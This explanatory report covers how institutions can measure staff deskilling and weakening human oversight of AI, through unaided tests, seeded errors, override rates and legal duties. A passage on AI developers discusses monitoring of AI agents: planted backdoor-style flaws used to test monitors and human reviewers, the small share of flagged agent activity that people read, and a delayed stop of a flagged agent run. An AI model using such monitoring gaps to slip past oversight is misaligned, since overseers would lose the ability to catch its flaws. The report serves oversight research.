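The clearest signs come from tests with a known right answer. An office can give a caseworker a closed file to decide without AI, or plant a mistake in the drafts she reviews. Figures the office already collects, such as how often reviewers change a draft, are harder to interpret because they can rise or fall for several reasons. Hiring figures, surveys and company reports are even weaker evidence about a particular institution.

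The table lists nine signs, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Sign | What to count | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Correct decisions on test files, without AI | Whether staff can still do the work | People may not try hard |
| Seeded errors | Share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |
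| Outage drill | Cases closed, and closed correctly, with the system off | Whether the office can work without it | Staff may postpone the hard cases |
| Time per case | Minutes between opening a file and signing | Whether anyone could have read the file | A long time doesn't prove that anyone did |
| Override rate | Share of drafts that reviewers change | Whether reviewers intervene at all | It falls when the AI improves and when reviewers get worse |
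| Successful appeals | Decisions reversed per 1,000 made | Some of the errors that got through | Few people appeal, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour |
| Junior hiring | Beginners hired | Whether anyone is in line to learn the work | Beginners may learn nothing |
| Staff surveys | What people say about their own skill | Where to test first | Confidence and skill can move apart |
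| Company disclosures | Annual reports that mention AI risk | What boards choose to publish | A company can't disclose a loss it hasn't noticed |

### Testing people without the AI

How well staff work without the software measures deskilling, and the share of its errors they catch measures oversight. An office needs both measures, because a caseworker may spot a misread report in a draft but write poor decisions on her own, or write good decisions on her own but approve whatever the software gives her. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security that reports no experiment of its own, combines the two by proposing regular tests of how many planted faults reviewers can find without help.

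Suppose each of the city office's twelve caseworkers decides 20 closed files without AI, for a total of 240 decisions. Experienced decision-makers from another office have agreed on the right answers beforehand. The margin of error on the difference between two years' results is about eight percentage points, so a drop from 80% right last year to 70% this year is probably real, while a drop to 75% could be due to chance.

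In an outage drill, the office switches the system off for a day. It normally closes about 50 cases a day, as it did before the AI arrived. If it closes only 20 during the drill, its staff have become slower, and somebody has to check those 20 cases to find out whether the staff have also become less accurate. Part of the delay may have nothing to do with skill, for example if nobody can find the old letter templates. A one-day drill also can't show what would happen in a longer outage, when the office would have to deal with the hard cases it had put aside. The accounting firm AccComp went through a much longer test by accident when it withdrew its software.

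### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Reviewers change a draft either because it is wrong or because they mistakenly think it is. The override rate therefore depends on the AI's error rate (*e*), the detection rate (*d*), and the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change (*f*):

Override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the AI gets 8% of drafts wrong, and reviewers correct 80% of those drafts and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones. In 10,000 cases, they correct 640 of the 800 wrong drafts and wrongly change 92 of the 9,200 correct ones. That makes 732 overrides, an override rate of 7.3%.

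A year later the override rate has fallen to about 3%. The AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped noticing its mistakes.

| | AI error rate | Detection rate | Override rate | Errors passed per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8% | 80% | 7.3% | 160 |
| The AI has improved | 2.5% | 80% | 3.0% | 50 |
| Reviewers have got worse | 8% | 26% | 3.0% | about 590 |

The number of errors reaching applicants has either fallen by more than two-thirds or nearly quadrupled, and the manager sees 3% in both cases.

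A steady override rate can also hide a decline in error detection. If the detection rate drops to 26% while reviewers begin to change 5.7% of the correct drafts instead of 1%, the override rate stays at 7.3%. This could happen if a manager set a target for overrides and reviewers met it by rewriting correct drafts.

The override rate is a useful sign when it is zero. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

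### How seeded errors resolve the ambiguity

Suppose the agency plants 100 errors among its drafts and reviewers catch 80. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or about eight percentage points, so the true detection rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. If reviewers catch only 26, it probably lies between 17% and 35%. These ranges are far apart, so 100 planted errors are enough to tell whether reviewers are still good at catching mistakes. The agency would need to plant 400 errors to halve the margin of error.

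The agency can then estimate how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a senior colleague checks the overrides and finds that reviewers rightly changed 2% of all drafts. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the AI's error rate is 2% ÷ 80%, or 2.5%. If they catch 26%, the error rate is about 8%. Both calculations assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

This assumption is hard to meet in an office that judges medical evidence. A planted error must resemble the mistakes the software makes, so the person who writes it must know the work well. An office that waits to start testing until its experts have retired may have nobody left who can write the test. Any such office also needs a safeguard to stop a planted draft from reaching an applicant if a reviewer signs it.

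*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes such tests for companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. Testers would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Clinical laboratories in the United States already have to process samples whose results only the regulator knows.

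Counting the flaws caught by automated monitors and people together can hide weak human review. If monitors catch 70 of 100 planted flaws and people catch ten of the remaining 30, the combined count is 80, but people caught only a third of the flaws the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who back them up. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command tested recruited users of its programming agent, not the company's own reviewers.

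They also warn that such tests probably overstate how many real flaws people catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeded errors. Real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that an airport can't judge its security officers by how many they find. A technique called threat image projection therefore inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer presses a button if she suspects something, and the system shows her at once whether the weapon was a projection. If it was, she inspects the bag again with the projection removed.

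An officer's hit rate is the share of projections she catches. Under European Union rules, officers with a hit rate below a set minimum have to take extra training.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how well this works. It analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The system placed a projection in about 2.9% of bags.

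Buser and colleagues first tested whether the hit rate was consistent. They split each officer's results at random into two halves and checked whether officers who did well in one half also did well in the other. With about 100 projections per officer, the reliability was 0.7, which means about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. They consider this enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 projections on average.

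These figures limit what a small office can measure. If the city office planted 30 errors a month, it would have 100 results in a little over three months, enough to estimate the detection rate for the whole office. But each caseworker would have seen only about eight of the errors. If caseworkers differed as much as the officers did, the office would need 100 results for each person. Collecting them would take about 40 months, and by then the caseworkers' skill might have changed.

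Buser and colleagues then compared the hit rates with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the officers in their bags. An increase of one standard deviation in an officer's hit rate went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But officers found only 79% of the real items, lower than their hit rate on projections, so the hit rate should not be read as the share of real items an officer would find.

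The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images. As more officers came close to a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart, and the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189. The study also had no usable data on false alarms, so an officer who pressed the button for every second bag could have looked more skilled than she was.

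Some projected threat images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 images and estimated that 34% of projections had a visible flaw or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected one onto a bag.

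Projection also changes the behaviour it measures. People overlook things they rarely see, and airports use projections partly to show officers images of weapons more often and give them feedback. Seeded errors might likewise make caseworkers more alert. That would be welcome, but the office would no longer know its detection rate once it stopped planting errors.

### What ordinary records can and cannot show

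A very short review time shows that a case wasn't properly checked. A reviewer who signs an 80-page file after 96 seconds hasn't read it. Taking 20 minutes doesn't prove that she has, since she may have spent the time on something else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking the number of cases waiting and comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

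Delays after a warning are also worth recording. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If such delays grow, reviewers may have more work than they can handle, though the delays do not show whether reviewers reach the right conclusions.

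Appeals reveal some errors, usually months later. An agency should count reversals per 1,000 decisions rather than the share of appeals that succeed, which can rise just because people with weak cases stop appealing. The agency will still miss most errors if few people appeal. Michigan, for example, reversed tens of thousands of fraud findings against people who had not appealed.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they discover each defect in AI-generated work during review, after review but before use, or once the work is in use. They would also record how serious the defect was and whether AI helped with the review. Any agency could keep the same record, but it would not show what share of all errors reviewers catch, because it omits errors that nobody discovers. If reviewers find 40 faulty drafts and appeals later reveal ten more, the reviewers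 seem to have caught 80% of the faulty drafts. But if another 150 were never discovered, the reviewers caught only 20%.

### How to find out whether AI caused the loss

A fall in unaided performance may have causes other than AI. The Polish colonoscopy study found such a fall, but it had no comparison group and so could not establish the cause.

Suppose a national agency plans to give an AI system to all 40 of its offices. It draws lots to choose which 20 offices get the system in January, and the others get it a year later. Every caseworker decides 20 closed files unaided in the December before the rollout, and another 20 the following December. The files come in two sets, and half the caseworkers start with set A and half with set B, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out.

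The closed files keep the mix of simple and difficult cases the same. In live work, if the software handles the simple applications by itself, caseworkers are left with the difficult ones and will make more mistakes even if they are as skilled as before.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% in the offices with AI and from 80% to 76% in the offices without it, perhaps because the law has changed, the best estimate of the AI's effect is a fall of six percentage points. Researchers who studied only the offices with AI would blame it for the full ten-point fall.

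They would still have to find out whether the caseworkers had lost skill or were making less effort. They could offer a randomly chosen half of each group a bonus for every correct decision. If the six-point difference disappears among people offered the bonus, reduced effort probably explains it. If the difference remains, lost skill is the likelier explanation. A drop to three points would suggest some of both.

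The researchers should analyse newcomers separately, since beginners can't lose a skill they never had, and record who leaves. If the best caseworkers resign because they dislike reviewing drafts, average skill falls even though nobody has become less skilled. Their departure also leaves the office worse off, but more practice would not bring them back.

### Signs from surveys and annual reports

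Nobody tests staff across a whole country in this way, so researchers look for signs in data that are easier to get. Employment records show whether firms hire fewer beginners, but not what the beginners they do hire learn.

Surveys can reach thousands of people cheaply, but people are poor judges of their own oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a programming agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong. In a survey, they would probably have said the work was going well.

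Annual reports are useful evidence because companies must publish them and boards answer for their contents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed that risk in substance, which the researchers defined as describing how it arises and giving concrete details such as controls, named systems or measurable targets.

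The Observatory sorts AI risks into ten categories. One, "workforce impacts", covers displaced workers and skills gaps. It appeared in 8.5% of the 2025 reports, up from 0.3% in 2020. No category covers the loss of human oversight. If a bank wrote that its staff could no longer check its AI system, the classifier might label the passage as workforce impacts or operational risk, and a reader of the totals would not find it.

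Sorting passages into these categories is also imprecise. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with those of one human annotator on 474 passages. For the risk categories, the average overlap was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they think the model often added valid labels the annotator had missed. The trend in whether reports mention AI risk at all is more dependable.

The model flagged harm from AI in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and the researchers read the passages and confirmed actual incidents in four. This is weak evidence that harm is rare. Companies have reasons not to publish their failures, and Jaworski and Sutton stress that "disclosure is not exposure". Deskilling is especially unlikely to appear because managers may not know about it, as happened at AccComp.

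### A dependency index and developers' usage data

The essay in Social Europe on what AI does well proposes a more direct measure, a "dependency index". An institution would regularly test its people without AI and track the gap between their performance with and without it. According to the essay, almost no institution records this gap.

The gap between staff accuracy with and without AI can mislead if an institution publishes it alone. Suppose caseworkers get 85% of test files right with AI and 80% without it. The supplier then improves the software, and they get 95% right with it and still 80% without it. The gap has grown from five points to 15, although nobody has lost any skill. If both original figures instead fell by ten points, the gap would stay at five even though the caseworkers had become less accurate both with and without AI. The institution should therefore publish both accuracy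 figures.

An index for a whole country would also need common tests. Every disability office could test its caseworkers on the same closed files, but an average of scores from caseworkers, radiologists and accountants would be hard to interpret. The essay does not work out these details.

AI developers publish figures on how much work they give to their own systems. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday. Such figures measure how much the company delegates, but its researchers might still be able to do the work themselves.

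Figures on human review are more direct evidence about oversight. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from this that dedicated safety reviewers see at most 0.0001% of the activity there. That share doesn't show how many problems are caught, because 50 well-chosen records might be enough to find a serious one, and engineers also see agents' work in the course of their own. To judge whether the review works, Anthropic would have to plant flaws and count how many its reviewers found. The companies also choose what to publish, and each uses its own measures, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

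### A figure that counts scenarios, not events

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.0% of its risk scenarios for AI agents at work involve the loss of decision-making and oversight. This figure does not measure the share of workplaces or incidents with the problem.

The researchers took 2,078 descriptions of job tasks from a US government database and asked an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to list up to five things that could go wrong if an agent were involved in each task. The model produced 8,356 scenarios. The researchers used AI to help sort these into categories, and 1,420 (17.0%) fell under lost decision-making and oversight.

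The percentage depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. La Malfa and colleagues told it to consider technical failures, the way people interact with agents, and wider effects on society. If they had asked only about technical failures, the share would probably have been much smaller, even with no change in any workplace. They say readers should not treat the frequencies as estimates of how often these risks occur.

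La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers to rate scenarios from their own occupations, and the average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5. Plausible events can still be rare, so the scenarios are more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence of how often skill is lost. Such a list is particularly useful because databases of AI incidents contain harms that somebody noticed and reported, and skill can fade without anyone noticing or reporting it. They also recommend regular skill assessments where AI assists workers, which would provide evidence of actual skill loss that the scenarios cannot.

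### What an agency could start this year

An office the size of the invented one could begin with five measures:

1. **An unaided test.** Each caseworker decides 20 closed files without AI once a year. At the office's usual pace of 50 cases a day, this takes about five working days.
2. **Seeded errors.** The office plants about 30 mistakes a month and calculates a detection rate for the whole office every few months, without ranking individuals.
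3. **A second look.** An experienced colleague checks every override and decides a few randomly chosen cases afresh, without seeing the draft. This helps the office estimate how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers spoil a good draft.
4. **A fuller log.** The office records the time per case, the override rate, reversals per 1,000 decisions, and when each mistake came to light.
5. **A day without the system.** The office holds one unannounced drill a year and checks the decisions for accuracy as well as counting them.

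The office can start any of these measures at any time, but it can only measure a baseline of its staff's unaided performance before they start using AI. Old files are a partial substitute. Experts could reassess decisions made before the system was introduced and estimate how many were right, as long as the files contain everything the caseworker knew. The files are often incomplete, because a caseworker may have learned the decisive fact on the phone. They also can't show how a particular caseworker would have done on today's test.

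The city office adopted its system two years ago, so it can no longer test its staff's skills before adoption. A test this year would give it a starting point for detecting further decline. The office could also compare its staff with those at an office that has not yet adopted AI by giving both the same files, although their skills may have differed from the beginning. That comparison will become impossible once every office uses the system.

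## When is it reasonable to let a skill or a human check go?

An institution can reasonably let a skill go if keeping it would be a greater burden than losing it, and if nobody needs the skill to judge the AI's work. It can drop a human check if tests show that reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Few institutions have the data to tell whether these conditions are met.

### The case for letting go

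Societies have dropped many skills with little regret. Gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to scribes, as Communications of the ACM notes. In the blog post *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) asks whether a person who gives up long division for a calculator has lost a skill or "unlearned" one. He defines unlearning as deskilling that a person chooses when the skill no longer has value to them.

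Practice also costs money. A caseworker who spends a week deciding old files by hand isn't deciding new ones, so applicants wait longer. If the software is more accurate than she is, the office might help them more by spending the same money on better software.

A human check can make a good system worse. The city office's caseworkers correct ten faulty drafts a month but also change 30 that were right. If each of those 30 changes produces a wrong decision, applicants receive 70 wrong decisions a month, compared with 50 if nobody checked the drafts.

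More generally, a check reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more drafts than they spoil:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

As in the formula for the override rate, *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change. If *d* is 80%, *f* is 1% and *e* is 8%, reviewers checking 10,000 drafts correct 640 and spoil 92. If the AI improves until *e* is 1%, they correct 80 and spoil 99. The office would then make fewer mistakes without the reviewers, even though they are as good as before.

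This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 80 errors would have left disabled people without an income and the 99 are small overpayments, the check is still worth having.

### What experiments show about people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

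Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on who was better at the task. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

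Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, deskilling could turn a useful check into a harmful one. An office that lets its reviewers' skill fade may later be right to conclude that it would do better without the reviewers.

The average loss may be less general than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of generative AI in which AI agents found and analysed 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of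 the agents' work.

Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and an older model, GPT-4. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, with GPT-5. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources.

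| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. The AI's score did not differ significantly from the scores of doctors who used the AI. The last figure in the table follows from other numbers in the paper by Chanda and colleagues and covers only some of the questions.

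The doctors lost accuracy in different ways. In the kidney trial, it was mostly by ignoring good advice. They corrected only 85 of 178 wrong answers after the AI showed them the right one, but gave up just one of 69 right answers when its advice was wrong. The dermatology physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They were most easily misled when the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, giving up a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support.

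*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later updated) tested 101 American physicians with GPT-5.4. The physicians improved but still scored below many AI systems, partly because they left out good suggestions. These results don't show that a hospital could do without doctors, because the physicians knew things that the AI missed. If they had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI.

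Written cases also make AI look better than it is, because someone has already selected the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the useful comparison is between doctors with AI and doctors without it. A hospital can use that comparison to decide whether to buy the software, but not to decide whether to drop the doctor's check.

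Evidence from daily practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Each radiologist read almost twice as many scans a month, and patient mortality did not change. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

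### Dividing the cases

An institution can also keep people on some cases and take them off others. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of the work, though the division may not have caused the improvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing cases by their stakes, so that a person approves each decision involving a large sum or a vulnerable applicant and monitors the rest.

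Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, proposes that AI read the scans it is confident about and clinicians read the others, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. When his team gave AI to 227 radiologists, their accuracy did not improve on average because they gave its advice too little weight.

Using an AI's confidence to decide when to rely on a person instead works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested the idea on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception, using GPT-5-mini and members of the public. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Choosing by confidence raised it by 0.4 points, because the AI was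 about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### A rule for keeping or dropping a skill

Suppose the national benefits agency wants its staff to be able to decide cases if the AI system fails for a month. Keeping them in practice costs 200,000 euros a year and would avoid a loss of 6 million euros in such a failure. The agency should keep the skill if the yearly chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss it would avoid, exceeds the yearly cost of practice.

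If the chance of a failure is 5% a year, practice avoids an expected loss of 300,000 euros and is worth its cost. At 2%, it avoids only 120,000 euros, and the agency would do better to save the money. The break-even chance is 200,000 ÷ 6 million, or about 3.3%.

The loss from a failure has to include what applicants lose. The agency pays to keep the skill in practice, but applicants go without money during a failure, so an agency that counts only its own budget will drop the skill too early. As Belshaw points out, it matters who decides that a skill is no longer valuable.

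### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers may use the skill every day even if they never decide a case by hand. If practice keeps the agency's detection rate at 70% instead of 30%, reviewers catch 800 more errors a year. At 500 euros an error, that is worth 400,000 euros a year, twice the cost of practice, even if the system never fails.

The agency also can't know the chance of a failure very precisely. If the chance is 5% a year, the probability of getting through ten years without a failure is 60%, compared with 82% if the chance is 2%. The agency therefore can't learn much about which figure is right from ten years without a failure. It would need almost 90 such years to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 3.3%.

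A failure can also affect many agencies at once. One agency's loss may be only 6 million euros because its neighbours would lend staff. If they all use the same supplier, the neighbours would need those staff themselves, and the loss might be 15 million. Even a 2% chance of such a failure would then justify the practice. If failures were independent, ten agencies could share one trained team for 20,000 euros each.

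Finally, a lost skill may take years to rebuild. The accounting firm AccComp needed about two years, with outside help. Suppose the agency estimates the chance at 2% and drops the skill, expecting to save a net 80,000 euros a year. It then learns that the true figure is 5%, and rebuilding takes four years. Over those years, the expected loss from being unprepared is 1.2 million euros, 15 times the yearly saving it expected. When the chance is uncertain, it makes sense to keep a small team in practice for longer than the rule suggests.

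### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Accountability is one reason to want a person to decide, even if the AI never made more mistakes than people do. Kevin Crowston, a professor of information science at Syracuse University, told Communications of the ACM that some decisions, particularly those that affect other people, must stay with humans, and that people must be able to account for their actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that naming a responsible manager does not meet this requirement if that manager neither understands the system nor can change it.

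Another reason to keep a human check is the right to be heard. An applicant may want to explain his illness to someone who could change her mind, even if she then refuses him. A third reason is consent, since a patient who agreed to let a doctor assess her has not necessarily agreed to let software do it.

A defender of automation can reply that a reliable process with a right of appeal meets all of these demands. The agency could give a senior official the power to switch the system off and hold her responsible for its results. It could let applicants speak to an appeals officer before a refusal takes effect, and ask at the start whether they want software or a person to decide. Many applicants might prefer a correct answer in a day to a sympathetic hearing in six months, and they wouldn't get that hearing from a caseworker who signs 300 drafts a day.

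This reply is convincing if the process works as described. But appeals help only people who use them, and many of those wrongly penalised in Michigan did not appeal. People can't choose freely between software and a person if the person takes six months longer. The appeals officers must also be able to judge a case without the AI, or they will repeat its mistakes. The agency could therefore stop having people decide every case, but it would still need some who can do so without the AI. The appeals office may be a good place to maintain this skill, because its staff would practise on disputed cases every week.

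### Can people learn to supervise work they have never done?

Some people expect skills in supervising AI to replace the skills that are lost. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, after which factory workers went from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines and programming machines.

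They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and automatic stops to having people approve every decision. They think that reviewing every decision usually turns into approval without real checking, or loses out to a cheaper and less safe alternative. In the city office, the system might halt if refusals doubled in a week, and a supervisor would then look for the cause.

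*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the comparison with factories fails. When machines replaced physical labor, people could move to mental work, but it is unclear what they would do if machines replaced that too. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will rarely be much more capable than people who use it. They treat chess as an exception, because a player can hardly do better than follow the computer. The experiments in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone suggest there may be more exceptions than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although better ways for people and AI to work together might remove some of them.

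People can learn part of how to supervise a task without doing it themselves. A statistician who has never decided a disability claim can notice that refusals have doubled, and can run a test with deliberately planted errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes two kinds of overseer, experts in the subject and "oversight experts" trained to detect AI failures. Airport security officers learn to recognise weapons on X-rays through immediate feedback from the system on whether they were right.

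Judging a single draft is harder. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But people improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. Most of them could not answer the questions on their own, and seeing the AI's reasoning did not enable them to catch its errors.

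They had no training as supervisors, so the experiment does not show that training would fail. An agency could test this by randomly dividing new staff into two groups. For a year, one group would decide cases by hand, while the other would review drafts with planted errors and learn after each draft whether they had missed any. If both groups then caught the same number of new errors, beginners would not need to do the old work to learn to supervise it. But someone would still have to plant the errors and know the right answers, so the agency could not give up the skill altogether.

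## What do laws require of institutions, and which measures work?

Laws on automated decisions usually require a person to take part, and some require that person to be competent, but they don't make institutions test whether the person can find the AI's mistakes. Airlines must test their pilots. Outside aviation, the remedy with the most direct evidence is to have people decide a case before they see the AI's answer. People who do this rely on the AI less, but they dislike it and may also ignore good advice. Most other proposals are untested.

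### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, so the Act would cover the invented disability office if it were in the EU. Having a caseworker sign each decision would not exempt it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft European Commission guidance, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

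The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the institution that uses it. Article 14 applies to the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
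- interpret its output correctly
- override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

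Article 26 requires someone who is able to oversee the system, not just someone who is present. But it doesn't prescribe a test of competence, or require reassessing someone who was competent when appointed but has since spent two years signing drafts. A rule can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that she can still tell when she should. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, makes a similar criticism.

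The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer controls many of its causes. A software company that puts a warning on the screen still can't give a caseworker more than four minutes to read a file. Warnings may not help much, since the professionals in the Commission's experiment followed biased advice as often as fair advice even after being warned about discrimination.

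The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person caught 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, together they would catch 51%, but the second person would add nothing if both missed the same ones.

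None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. Duties for uses such as benefits, hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The core requirements stayed the same.

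Official advice on what counts as competence is also still to come. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. Until then, institutions can consult the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

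A European technical standard may matter more in practice, because the Act presumes that providers who follow an officially recognised standard meet the requirements it covers. The German standards body, DIN, published a draft on human oversight in August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes overload, a review of who has been assigned to oversee the system, and testing for automation bias, which could require more than the awareness of that bias in Article 14.

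### When a signature is not enough

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

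As the World Economic Forum article notes, regulators don't accept that an institution can avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. They think the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get no explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know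 how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

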